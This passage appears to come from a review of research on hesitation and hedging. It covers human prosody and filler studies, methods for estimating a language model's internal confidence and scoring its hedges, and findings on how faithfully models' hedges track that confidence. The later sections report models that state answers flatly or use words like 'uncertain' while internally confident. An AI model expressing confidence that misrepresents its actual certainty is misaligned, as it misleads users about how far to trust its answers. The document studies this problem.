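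The voice carries some information about accuracy. *Distinct signatures of subjective confidence and objective accuracy in speech prosody* (Goupil and Aucouturier, 2021) tested 40 people who sat alone, with no audience. A made-up word flashed on a screen for 16 milliseconds, and a pattern then covered it. Participants chose between two words, said their choice aloud and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The researchers varied how soon the pattern appeared so they could separate the effects on the voice of what people saw, whether they were right and how sure they felt.

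Pitch fell towards the end of the word when speakers were confident. There it varied only with confidence, while earlier in the word it varied with both confidence and accuracy. Loudness varied with accuracy rather than confidence. When speakers were fully confident, a computer program using pitch, loudness and duration scored about 60% at detecting correct answers, compared with about 50% for guessing. This signal is weak, and Goupil and Aucouturier leave open whether human listeners can use it.

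Duration was less dependable. Confident speakers took slightly longer to say the word in this task, but other researchers have linked confidence with faster speech. Goupil and Aucouturier also cite two studies of response times in which people judged someone else's confidence well only if they had done the task themselves. To interpret a three-second pause, a listener needs some idea of how long the question should take to answer. Listeners in the quiz experiments could presumably guess this, but someone listening to a specialist often can't.

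### Predicting what comes next

In conversation, listeners also use hesitations to predict what a speaker is about to say. In Barr's *Trouble in Mind*, 18 speakers described abstract shapes to an assistant. They began 44 of 100 descriptions of new shapes with "um", but only 18 of 104 descriptions of shapes they had already described. Other people then heard recorded descriptions and had to pick the right shape. They picked a new shape about 0.3 seconds faster when "um" came before its description than when a cough or sniffle did. After an "um", they tended to start moving the mouse towards the new shape before the speaker had said anything about it.

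Barr and Seyfeddinipur (2010), in *The role of fillers in listener attributions for speaker disfluency*, tested whether listeners have learned only that new things tend to follow "um" or whether they work out what is giving a particular speaker trouble. In each round, 92 students heard one speaker describe abstract images until the images were familiar. They then saw a familiar image beside one that no one had described, and heard either the same speaker or a different one begin with "um" or with a cough or sniffle.

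What listeners expected after "um" depended on what was new to the person speaking. Only one of the two images was new to the same speaker, while both were new to a different speaker, even though the listener already knew one of them. If listeners had only learned to associate "um" with what was new to themselves, the change of speaker should have made no difference.

Barr and Seyfeddinipur also describe a 2007 experiment by Arnold and colleagues, in which listeners normally expected a disfluent speaker to name an odd shape rather than something ordinary like an apple. When the researchers told them that the speaker had a disorder that made everyday objects hard to recognise, they no longer expected the odd shape.

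Young children make similar adjustments. In Orena and White (2015), three-year-olds stopped expecting a new object after an "uh" if the speaker had already shown that she often forgot the names of ordinary things. In *What's New to You?* (Yoon, Jin and colleagues, 2021), four-year-olds played a picture game in which an adult said things like "Point to thee... um... it looks like... the bunny". If the adult had named pictures with them earlier, the children looked more at the unfamiliar picture during the hesitation. The effect disappeared when the speaker was a newcomer to whom every picture was unfamiliar. In a second experiment, children kept track of which pictures each of two adults knew.

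The same reasoning should lead listeners to discount hesitations from someone speaking a second language, who may know the answer and be looking for the English word. But listeners can do this only if they know about the difficulty, and even then they have to guess how much of a pause it explains.

Listeners can also learn from where a knowledgeable speaker hesitates. Barr had 12 people learn made-up names for groups of colours from recordings of a supposed expert. They learned faster when the expert sounded sure about typical colours and unsure about borderline ones (an average of 1.4 rounds of study) than when the hesitations didn't match the groups (1.9 rounds). These data were preliminary, and the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

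A rival account, the temporal delay hypothesis, explains these benefits without any inference about the speaker. It holds that people recognise a word faster after any delay, perhaps because they have had more time to prepare for it. Corley and Hartsuiker (2011), in *Why Um Helps Auditory Word Recognition*, tested this with instructions such as "Now press the button for the..." followed by the name of one of two pictures. They put a delay either just before the name or earlier in the sentence, so the total wait was the same. Responses were faster when the delay came just before the name, by 32 milliseconds for an "um", 27 for silence and 56 for an artificial tone. These three effects did not differ reliably.

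The delay also helped no more with blurred pictures of less common objects than with clear pictures of common ones. If the "um" had made people expect something hard to name, it should have helped more with the difficult pictures. So delay alone can explain why people recognise a word faster after "um", but not why listeners expect one thing from a speaker who knows the pictures and another from a speaker who doesn't, because the delay is the same for both. Both accounts may well be right about different parts of comprehension.

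These experiments also don't settle whether listeners distinguish "uh" from "um". Barr found an advantage only for "um", but Barr and Seyfeddinipur cite an experiment by Fox Tree in which only "uh" helped people recognise the next word. Kirjavainen, Crible and Beeching (2021), in *Can filled pauses be represented as linguistic items?*, conclude from their review that the two have similar effects on comprehension and recall. That agrees with Brennan and Williams, so listeners probably miss much of whatever speakers express by choosing one over the other.

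### When doubt sounds like dishonesty

A listener who hears effort in a speaker's voice may conclude that the speaker is lying. In *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021) took recordings of made-up words, without any "um"s, and randomly varied their melody, loudness and speed. They played 880 pairs to each of 20 French speakers. Participants chose which version of the word sounded more certain in one session, and which sounded more dishonest in another, a week apart. The researchers then compared the chosen versions with the rejected ones to work out what doubt and dishonesty sounded like to the participants.

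Listeners judged voices to be doubtful or dishonest based on nearly the same features: rising pitch, a quieter beginning and slower speech. When participants judged the same pair of voices for certainty in one session and honesty in the other, their choices agreed 61% of the time. Chance agreement would be 50%, and the result was not far below the 66% to 70% agreement when they judged a repeated pair for the same quality. Goupil and colleagues think these features come from mental effort, which people associate with both doubt and lying. The link between effort and lying is questionable, since research on whether liars reliably show signs of effort has produced mixed results.

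In a second study, the researchers altered the same recordings to sound doubtful, certain, dishonest or honest, and played them to new listeners. They told one group of 20 that the speakers had been answering questions of varying difficulty, and asked them to judge how certain the speakers were. Seventeen rated the doubtful voices as less certain, and no one rated them as more certain. The researchers told another 20 that the speakers were playing poker and might be bluffing. Eight of these listeners thought the speakers were lying when they sounded hesitant, seven thought so when they sounded confident, and five showed no clear pattern.

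English and Spanish speakers who had never been exposed to French rated the certainty of the voices the same way the French listeners did. People seem to agree about what doubt sounds like, at least across these three European languages, but they disagree about what that sound means once they suspect the speaker has a reason to fake it. In an interview, a negotiation or a police station, listeners may treat an honest person's hesitation as evidence against that person.

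### What hesitating costs the speaker

Listeners thought less of the actress in the study by Avcı and colleagues just because she stumbled over her script, and the job candidates who delayed their answers got weaker recommendations. Since listeners penalise hesitation, speakers have a reason to hide their doubts. But Swerts and colleagues note that speakers can also save face by showing them. Someone who sounded unsure looks less foolish if the answer turns out to be wrong.

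A simple calculation shows how these two pressures could keep hesitation honest. Let c be the reputation that a speaker loses by sounding unsure, and k the additional reputation lost by sounding sure and being wrong. If the speaker has a probability p of being right, sounding unsure is the better choice when

c < (1 − p)k, or equivalently p < 1 − c/k.

If the penalty for being confidently wrong is five times the penalty for hesitating, speakers do better to sound unsure whenever they are less than 80% sure. If there were no penalty for hesitating, they would have no reason to sound sure of anything they might be wrong about. The penalty for hesitating therefore helps keep hesitations honest, because it discourages people from feigning doubt about things they know. But it isn't enough on its own, because if no one ever checks the answers, there is no penalty for being confidently wrong and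 everyone does best to sound certain.

Brennan and Williams, Avcı and colleagues, and others who asked listeners to rate speakers measured something like c, but not k. Their listeners judged strangers and usually never learned whether the answers were right. In everyday life, listeners who deal with the same person for years can find out, and can remember who was confidently wrong.

The calculation also assumes that speakers choose how they sound, which is only partly true. People can suppress fillers, as the lecturers did in front of an audience, and Goupil and Aucouturier cite evidence that people adjust their voices to persuade. A penalty for hesitating will change these behaviours more than it changes the delay.

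The same penalty, c, also falls on people whose hesitations have little to do with doubt, such as those who are nervous or speaking a second language. They incur it every time they speak, even though they may be as sure of their answers as anyone else.

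## Measuring a model's internal confidence and the strength of its hedges

Smith and Clark could ask their students how sure they had felt. A tester can ask a model the same question, but the reply is also generated text and may match the model's internal confidence no better than its hedges do. Testers therefore have to estimate internal confidence in other ways and score, on the same scale, how certain the hedge sounds.

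### Token probabilities

The cheapest estimate uses the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it wrote. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, average them over the length of the answer. If the answer to a question X consists of the tokens r₁ to rₙ, its internal confidence C is

C = exp[(1/n) Σ log P(rᵢ | X, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁)]

This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Simply multiplying them would make long answers look doubtful because they are long.

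The calculation costs almost nothing once the model has answered, but it requires access to the probabilities. Commercial services typically hide them, as Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*

The main problem with token probabilities is that they measure confidence in a wording rather than in its meaning. Suppose a model would begin its answer with "Hockey" 50% of the time, "Ice hockey" 40% and "Lacrosse" 10%. It gives hockey a 90% chance overall, yet the answer "Hockey" gets a confidence of only 0.5. In full sentences, averaging over the tokens can instead overstate confidence. If seven tokens of routine grammar have a probability of 0.99 each and "hockey" has 0.5, the geometric mean is 0.91, which hides most of the doubt about the sport.

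One way around this is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and measure the probability the model assigns to "true". This requires a second call to the model and doesn't always work. When Tao and colleagues tried it with the open model gpt-oss-120b on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the probability separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

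The scale of the confidence score is another difficulty. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) uses a token-based score that has no upper limit. It divides the score by 8, a number chosen from the range seen in early experiments, and caps the result at 1. A raw score of 6 becomes 0.75, but dividing by 10 would have made it 0.60. The choice of divisor wouldn't matter if testers only ranked answers by confidence, but they compare confidence with hedges by subtracting one number from the other.

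### Sampling consistency

Most studies of faithfulness ask the model the same question repeatedly and count how often it stands by its answer. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, draw k = 20 further answers, A₁ to A₂₀, and have a second model check each against the original claim A:

C(A) = 1 − (number of answers that contradict A) / k

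This method works with any model a tester can query, but each question takes about twenty times as much computation, not counting the checks. The checks seem reliable for short answers. On 100 examples, confidence scores from the checking model correlated at 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' labels.

Comparing meanings instead of strings solves the "ice hockey" problem. A tester can also sort all the answers into groups with the same meaning and use the share in each group. Semantic entropy, a related measure, summarises how spread out the groups are. If a share p_g of the answers falls in group g, then

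H = −Σ p_g log₂ p_g

If a model answers a question ten times, with six answers of "hockey" and four of "lacrosse", the entropy of its answers is 0.97 bits. Changing one "lacrosse" to "basketball" raises the entropy to 1.30 bits but leaves the share of "hockey" at 0.6. A hedge on "hockey" should follow that share, which describes the model's confidence in that answer, because the entropy describes its uncertainty about the question as a whole.

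The counting rule also affects the result. Suppose ten further answers are six "hockey", two "lacrosse" and two "I don't know". Only two contradict "hockey", so the formula above gives 0.8. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) instead checks whether each further answer supports the claim. A strict checker would give 0.6, because "I don't know" does not support "hockey".

The way the tester draws the answers also affects measured confidence. The temperature setting controls how strongly a model favours its most likely tokens. A model that is split 60 to 40 between two one-token answers will choose the first 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 88% of the time at 0.2, and every time at 0. For this reason, *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) samples without adjusting the temperature. *MetaFaith* (Liu and colleagues)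 used beam search, which looks for the most probable answers instead of drawing them at random, so the share of answers that agree with a given answer may not match how often the model would give it.

A model can also repeat the same error every time. If it names Sydney as Australia's capital in all twenty samples, C is 1, which misleads anyone who takes C as the chance that the answer is right. More samples won't expose the error, because they come from the same model.

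A model's answers can also vary for reasons other than doubt. "Who won the World Cup?" has many right answers, depending on the year and the sport. Yona and colleagues tried to remove ambiguous questions so that variation would reflect the model's uncertainty.

### Probes and other uses of hidden states

A probe is a small model trained to predict something from a larger model's hidden states. To build one for confidence, a researcher runs the larger model on many questions, records its hidden states, and labels each case with the quantity the probe should predict. Tao and colleagues describe probes that predict semantic entropy. The researcher has to sample the larger model repeatedly to get the labels, but the finished probe can estimate the entropy from the hidden states of a single run.

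Probes require more access than the other methods because a tester must read the model's internal activations. Most commercial models therefore can't be probed by anyone outside the company that developed them.

A probe's training labels determine what it measures. A probe trained on semantic entropy inherits the faults of sampling, including high confidence in errors the model repeats. If the labels instead record whether answers were right, the probe predicts accuracy, so it could give "Sydney" a low score even though the model never answers anything else. That would help catch mistakes, but it would make a faithful "certainly" look dishonest. A probe may also rely on patterns specific to its training questions, such as their topic, and fail on other questions, so a tester has to check it on new kinds of question.

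Hidden states can also contribute without a trained probe. Gani and colleagues use a method called Recurrent Confidence Chain for models that write out their reasoning in steps. It compares the hidden states of neighbouring steps to decide which token probabilities to count, and then blends each step's confidence q with the running value p from earlier steps:

pᵢ = 0.4qᵢ + 0.6pᵢ₋₁

If the running value is 0.9 and the next step scores only 0.4, the new value is 0.70. The blending accounts for doubts that carry over from earlier steps, but it can also make a hedge look unnecessary when confidence drops suddenly.

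### How certain a hedge sounds

Decisiveness, D, measures how certain a sentence sounds to a reader on a scale from 0 to 1. Yona and colleagues define it as the probability a reader would assign to a claim being true, judging only from the response.

The simplest way to measure the strength of a hedge is to look it up in a table of human ratings. Eikema and colleagues built one from a 2022 review of studies of what people mean by such words. "Possible" covers probabilities from 0.40 to 0.55, "likely" from 0.55 to 0.70, and "very likely" from 0.80 to 0.90. A table doesn't work for a sentence such as "I'm not really sure about this, but I think it may be hockey", which contains three hedges. Most researchers therefore use a language model as a judge, giving it a few scored examples and having it pick out each claim and rate how decisively the answer states it.

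Judges vary widely in how closely their scores match human ratings. For *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues added hedges to 300 short answers and compared judges' scores with human ratings of the same hedges. Their own judge and instructions produced a correlation of 0.665. The set-up from Yona and colleagues produced only 0.210, although in its original test its average score for each phrase had broadly agreed with people's. Gani and colleagues later got 0.884 on short answers with a newer judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 0.629 on longer texts. A smaller version of that judge had a correlation of 0.436 when it rated short answers one at a time and 0.827 when it rated them in batches of twenty.

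A judge's own knowledge may also affect its score. Tao and colleagues cite work by Belem and colleagues in which the numbers that models assigned to hedges depended heavily on the models' prior beliefs. For example, a judge that has learned that the Stanley Cup is a hockey trophy may rate "possibly hockey" as more decisive than "possibly lacrosse".

### A dataset of human ratings

The survey that researchers most often use to check their judges covers only 18 phrases. Tao and colleagues collected ratings for a much wider range of hedged sentences. They had four language models answer 200 questions in many different ways at five levels of confidence, from high confidence to refusing to answer. They then took 10,000 of these sentences and had five online workers rate how confident each one sounded, from 0 to 100.

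This produced 50,000 ratings, many of them careless. Some workers gave 100 to sentences that declined to answer, although the instructions said to give 0. Tao and colleagues identified workers who had followed that instruction, calculated the average and standard deviation of their ratings at each level, and discarded any worker's rating that was more than one standard deviation from the average. Only 12,762 ratings remained, and 1,622 sentences still had the three or more ratings needed for the final test set.

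That is about a quarter of the ratings. If the other workers' ratings had followed a bell curve with the same average and spread, about two thirds would have been kept. The rest disagreed far more, either through carelessness or because they read the sentences differently, and the screening doesn't distinguish between the two. The final dataset therefore understates how much people differ. It also favours ratings that fit the language models' intended level of confidence.

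There is still some disagreement. Ratings for "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021" ranged from 45 to 65. Tao and colleagues say that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably be read as either 30% or 70% confidence.

Five people gave ratings of 70 to 85 to one of their examples, an unhedged statement that two people first met in South Carolina, and 85 to 95 to a sentence that began "I'm positive". Gani and colleagues instruct the judge to give a plain statement such as "The answer is 100" the maximum score of 1. If readers generally treat plain statements as less than certain, those instructions exaggerate how overconfident unhedged answers sound.

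Tao and colleagues also trained a small language model, which they call a mapper, to turn a sentence into a confidence score. The table compares its typical error (root mean squared error) with that of GPT-5 as a judge. Tao and colleagues estimated the costs and times for scoring answers to SimpleQA.

| Method | Typical error, in points out of 100 | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with the instructions from Yona and colleagues | 16.7 | $3.12 | 638 seconds |
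| GPT-5 asked directly for a score | 13.5 | $0.53 | 678 seconds |
| Mapper trained on human ratings | 7.1 | near zero | 1.3 seconds |

The mapper takes little enough compute to use during training, when a developer might need to score millions of sentences. But it was trained on sentences and ratings collected in the same way as those in the test, which gives it an advantage over GPT-5. Its lead may be smaller on hedges from other sources.

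A single number for a hedge's strength can't show how far readers disagree about it. Suppose a model's internal confidence is 0.5, and half of readers take "I believe" to mean 0.3 while the other half take it to mean 0.7. The average reading matches the model's confidence, but every reader is off by 0.2. Yeh and colleagues represent a hedge as a distribution over readers, with one quantity for the average reading and another for how closely readers agree. However, they built their list of hedges from the scores of several language models, so the spread measures how much those models' scores differ, which may not match how much people disagree.

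### The faithfulness score

With both numbers in hand, the score for a single claim is

F = 1 − |D − C|

and the score for a response is the average over its claims. Suppose a model answers "I am fairly sure it is hockey", and six of ten further answers agree. Then C = 0.6. If a judge gives "I am fairly sure" a decisiveness of 0.8, F = 0.8. A flat "It is hockey", with D = 1, would score 0.6.

The score falls with too much hedging as well as too little. "It might be hockey", with D = 0.4, would also score 0.8. A tester who wants to know whether a model overstates or understates its confidence should therefore also report D − C.

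A model that always sounds certain can get a high average F over a test if it is confident on most questions. Its D is always 1, so its F equals C on each question, and its average F equals its average confidence. Both models in the table are usually confident. One always sounds certain, and the other's hedges follow its confidence but are always off by 0.2.

| Internal confidence | Answers out of 100 | F if always certain | F if hedges miss by 0.2 |
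|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| **Average over answers** | | **0.84** | **0.80** |
| **Average over the three levels** | | **0.50** | **0.80** |

The model that never hedges scores better on the plain average, even though readers can't tell from its wording which answers to doubt. It scores worse when each level of confidence has equal weight.

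Yona and colleagues do this with a measure called conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG. They sort answers into ten bins by internal confidence, average F within each bin, and then average the ten results. If every bin contains some of its answers, a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5, regardless of the mix of easy and hard questions.

### What an uninformative hedger scores

Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the score for hedging that has nothing to do with confidence. That is right for a model that always sounds certain, and for one that switches at random between D = 1 and D = 0. It is too low for a model that hedges everything by the same moderate amount. If D always equals d and confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1,

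cMFG = 1 − [d² + (1 − d)²] / 2

A model that adds "probably" to every answer (d = 0.7) scores 0.71, one that always sounds evenly balanced (d = 0.5) scores 0.75, and one that chooses D at random from the whole range scores 0.67. All of these hedges are useless because they don't depend on the model's confidence, yet the first two score above 0.70, the highest score that Yona and colleagues report for any model.

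A model that hedges exactly backwards, with D = 1 − C, also scores 0.5. When every bin is filled, the lowest possible score is 0.25, not the 0 that Eikema and colleagues describe as the score for inverted hedging.

A cMFG of 0.7 doesn't show that a model's hedges carry information. A tester should compare it with the best score a constant hedge could get on the same answers, and check whether D rises with C. In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues also compute the rank correlation between D and C, which adding "probably" to every sentence wouldn't raise.

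Empty bins can also distort the score. Suppose a model's confidence always lies between 0.6 and 1, and its hedges match it perfectly. Only four of the ten bins contain answers. If the tester fills the other six with the baseline of 0.5, the model scores 0.70, slightly less than a model that uses "probably" in every answer.

Gani and colleagues fix this with a variant called cMFG*. They put an equal number of answers in each bin, weight each bin by the width of the range it covers, and ignore levels of confidence that the model never reaches. The perfect model then scores 1. But scores on the two versions aren't comparable, and the baseline is no longer 0.5. A model that always sounds certain, with confidence spread evenly from 0.6 to 1, scores 0.8 on cMFG*.

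### Choices for the tester

Scoring whole answers can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose an answer makes one claim with D = 1 and C = 0.5, and another with D = 0.5 and C = 1. Each claim scores 0.5, but D and C both average 0.75, so scoring the averages would give a perfect 1. Scoring each claim avoids this but requires a judge to separate the claims. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) scores each sentence as a compromise, which takes less compute and is easier to interpret. This works well for short sentences but less well for sentences like "Hockey, which probably began in Canada, awards the Stanley Cup", which makes two claims and hedges only one.

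*MetaFaith* uses twenty samples and says that ten is generally enough. That seems reasonable for an average over a thousand questions, but a result of six out of ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8, which is a poor basis for judging one hedge. Chance also lowers the average score, so part of any gap below 1 is measurement noise. If the true rate is 0.6 and the hedge has a decisiveness of exactly 0.6, the expected F is 0.88 with ten samples and 0.91 with twenty.

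The tester should choose an estimator before looking at the hedges. *MetaFaith* reports leaving other estimators out of its main experiments because they agreed poorly with decisiveness. Choosing an estimator for its agreement with the hedges makes models look more faithful than they would under the rejected ones. Reporting several estimators is safer, especially for reasoning models, where Gani and colleagues found that estimators disagreed about the same text.

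A study also needs a rule for handling refusals. Yona and colleagues exclude them because a refusal contains no claim to score. In their tests, models declined about 1% of questions normally and 10% when told to express uncertainty. If the declined questions are the hardest, the scores under the uncertainty prompt cover an easier set of questions.

Finally, the tester can judge a hedge by what people take it to mean or by how the model uses it. Liu and Cohan take the second approach and calculate a hedge's "marker internal confidence", the average C of the sentences in which a model uses it. If a model's "perhaps" sentences have an average C of 0.85, then "perhaps" means 0.85 for that model on that task. A developer who knows these averages could tell readers what the model's hedges mean.

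The tester has to work out these meanings on one set of questions and test them on another, because reusing the same questions would inflate the match. Different hedges must also have different meanings, since a model that says "perhaps" before every answer is perfectly consistent but gives no sign of which answers are less certain. Meanings based on the model's own usage give a fairer test of whether it hedges consistently. For a chatbot whose users know only the ordinary meanings of the words, the tester should use the human ratings.

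## Do models' hedges follow their internal confidence?

Models' hedges follow their internal confidence only loosely. Readers can often learn something about a model's confidence from whether it hedges, but much less from which hedge it picks. The same word can stand for very different levels of confidence on different tasks.

### Telling models to hedge

The earliest tests found almost no hedges. In 2024 Yona and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Google's Gemini factual questions. Without special instructions, the models didn't hedge a single answer, although they were unsure of some. On PopQA, a set of questions that often concern obscure people and works, even the most confident model had an average confidence of only about 0.8. On cMFG, the faithfulness measure that gives every level of confidence equal weight, a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5, and these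 models scored between 0.52 and 0.57.

The researchers then told the models to hedge whenever they were uncertain. The score of the largest Gemini model, Ultra, rose from 0.54 to 0.70 on PopQA, but only from 0.54 to 0.59 on a set of real users' queries. Adding four worked examples to the instruction raised GPT-4's PopQA score from 0.58 to 0.63 but lowered Gemini Ultra's from 0.70 to 0.53. Since a model can score about 0.71 by adding "probably" to everything, these gains don't show that the hedges were informative. Yona and colleagues plotted decisiveness against confidence for two of the best results and found only a weak link. The models hedged some high-confidence answers and stated others without hedging that they would often have contradicted if asked again.

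*MetaFaith* (2025) extended the test to 16 models and 10 datasets, including mathematics, science and common sense. A plain instruction to express uncertainty again helped only a little. Liu and colleagues also tried 12 prompting methods that were more elaborate, and some of them, such as worked examples, helped but not enough. Methods designed to match stated confidence to accuracy could make hedges less faithful, because a model that is sure of a wrong answer has to hedge to match its accuracy but sound sure to match its own confidence.

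Their own remedy draws on metacognition, people's ability to monitor their own thinking. They had one language model write instructions telling another to reflect on how sure it is and express that in its answer. The instructions improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the resulting answers to those from a simpler instruction 83% of the time. In the best case, a model starting at 0.5 would reach about 0.8. That is a real gain, but a model can score 0.75 just by sounding evenly balanced about everything. It therefore matters whether the instructions also made hedges better at separating high-confidence answers from low-confidence ones, and a later test suggests they may not have.

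### Judging a model by its own usage

These scores all depend on what people take the words to mean. In May 2026, Liu and Cohan instead judged each model by how that model uses the words. They tested 13 models, from the tiny Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets.

They defined a hedge's meaning, for a given model and task, as the model's average internal confidence in the sentences where it uses that hedge (its "marker internal confidence"). They estimated this confidence from 20 further answers to each question and ignored hedges that a model used fewer than ten times. They also treated the absence of a hedge as a marker, with its own average.

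The researchers told every model to express its uncertainty by hedging, with at most one hedge per sentence, so the results describe how models choose hedges on request. A model that did well might still never hedge for a user who hasn't asked it to. They also turned reasoning off, or used the lowest setting for models that didn't allow this.

To test whether hedges kept the same meaning across questions, researchers calculated the model's average confidence for each hedge on one set of questions and used it to predict the model's confidence on others. Depending on the model, the typical error was between 0.08 and 0.16 on new questions from the same task, and between 0.12 and 0.29 on questions from a different task.

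A model can have a low error, such as 0.08, even if its hedges are uninformative. If its confidence is nearly always around 0.9, guessing 0.9 for every hedge will also give small errors. The spread column in the table helps rule this out. It gives the standard deviation of the hedges' meanings within a task, divided by their mean, so a higher figure means the hedges differ more in meaning. The last two columns show how well the order of the hedges agrees between tasks, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

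| Model | Error, same task | Error, other tasks | Spread of meanings | Rank agreement | Rank agreement without "no hedge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
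| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

The two Gemini 3 models have the smallest errors and the narrowest spread. If their hedges average 0.80, a spread of 0.08 means a typical hedge is only about 0.06 above or below that. Their hedges are stable largely because nearly all of them express about the same level of confidence.

Across the 13 models, the spread of the hedges ran from 0.08 to 0.29, while internal confidence generally ranged from near 0 to near 1 within a task. The hedges therefore miss most of the variation they should express. An honest hedge should also vary by degrees, but on this evidence models' hedges distinguish only a few coarse levels of confidence. The larger models' hedges tended to form several clusters of similar meaning, while the smaller models' hedges mostly formed one. But more accurate models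 also had a narrower spread overall (r = −0.61), so greater capability hasn't brought finer distinctions.

The internal confidence behind a single use of a hedge can also be far from that hedge's average. Qwen3-32B wrote "I am uncertain that Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, Serbia" with an internal confidence of 1.00, although its average for "uncertain" on that task was 0.35. Liu and Cohan found that the hedges with the highest internal confidence were also the furthest from what people take them to mean, which suggests that models use some hedges habitually, even when their internal confidence is high.

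### Is the information in whether a model hedges at all?

Much of the rank agreement between tasks depended on including sentences without a hedge. With those sentences included, 11 of the 13 models scored 0.68 or more, which suggested that they kept their hedges in much the same order from task to task even though the meanings shifted. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, agreement fell for 11 models, and the average across all 13 dropped from 0.73 to 0.39.

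One reliable distinction could raise the score by itself. If unhedged sentences always rank highest and a model's three hedges fall below them in random order, the expected rank agreement is still 0.6. Liu and Cohan conclude that the apparent consistency comes largely from the difference between hedging and not hedging, and that models don't reliably distinguish one hedge from another.

This reading fits most of the models, but it slightly understates how well the most common hedges track confidence. In the same study's results for six of Qwen3-32B's hedges, "probably" stands for higher confidence than "possibly" on all 11 tasks, and the lowest of the six is always "possibly" or "might", sometimes tied. Yet the model's overall rank agreement without "no hedge" is only 0.27, presumably because its other hedges are ordered much less consistently. Llama 3.3 70B is a clearer exception, since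 its agreement rose to 0.80 when unhedged sentences were excluded.

The reading may also overstate how much confidence the absence of a hedge indicates, because stable rankings don't show that a model is much surer of its unhedged sentences. On SciQ, a set of school science questions, GPT-5's unhedged sentences had a lower average internal confidence (0.74) than those with "most likely" (0.81). That is one model on one task, and Qwen3-32B's unhedged sentences averaged 0.99 on the same questions. It would be useful to see the gap between hedged and unhedged sentences for every model, since the rank scores don't measure it.

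Hedges probably vary with internal confidence in most models, but only weakly, and a developer can't assume that they do in a particular model. It is safer for a reader to treat "probably" and "perhaps" as the same warning than as two levels of confidence.

### The same word on different tasks

An honest hedge should also mean the same thing in every subject, and models do badly at this. The table shows what four of Qwen3-32B's hedges meant on six of the tasks.

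| Hedge | SimpleQA (hard facts) | HaluEval (spotting false answers) | AmbigNQ (users' queries) | SelfAware (some unanswerable) | MMLU (exam questions) | SciQ (school science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| might | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

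The model's confidence varies more with the task than with the hedge word. "Possibly" on the school science questions indicates far more confidence than "probably" on the hard factual ones. Someone who learned the model's habits from science homework would trust its answer about an obscure date far too much.

The same hedge indicates higher internal confidence on easy tasks than on hard ones. In several of the 13 models, the correlation between a hedge's meaning and the model's accuracy on the task was above 0.6. A model that chose its hedges at random would also produce this pattern, because each hedge's meaning would be the model's average confidence on the task. The order of "probably" and "possibly" shows that the models don't choose hedges at random, but the confidence behind a hedge depends more on the task's difficulty than on which hedge the model uses.

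The meaning of people's hedges also shifts with context. Ulmer and colleagues cite evidence that people take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when it describes something common. A reader could in principle adjust for context similarly with a model, by discounting "probably" on hard questions. But the reader would need to know which questions are hard for the model, and readers want hedges because they don't know this.

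Liu and Cohan also tried a one-sentence version of the metacognitive instruction from *MetaFaith* on four models, telling them that they had "high metacognitive sensitivity" and excellent awareness of their own confidence. The spread of meanings narrowed in all four, for example from 0.29 to 0.13 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.22 to 0.15 in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Errors within a task rose slightly. So the kind of prompt that makes hedges look more faithful when judged by how people read them can also make them less distinct from one another. This may be because the prompt mostly shifts a model's general tone towards a level that suits its average confidence. The full *MetaFaith* instructions are more elaborate and may do better.

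None of these experiments put the models under pressure to sound certain. The closest evidence is the role-playing test by Ulmer and colleagues, in which calibration varied widely with the role the model played. They compared hedges with whether the answers were correct, not with internal confidence, so the models' confidence may have changed along with their wording. That seems unlikely to explain all of the variation, since the questions were the same.

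### Do hedges at least predict accuracy?

A hedge that helps predict which answers are wrong may be useful to a reader whether or not it reflects the model's internal confidence. Hedges from older models helped somewhat. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested nine models from 2023 on 284 multiple-choice questions, using 49 different prompts. Answers with phrases such as "I'm certain" were right only 53% of the time, and answers with hedges were right 32% of the time, where guessing would get 25%.

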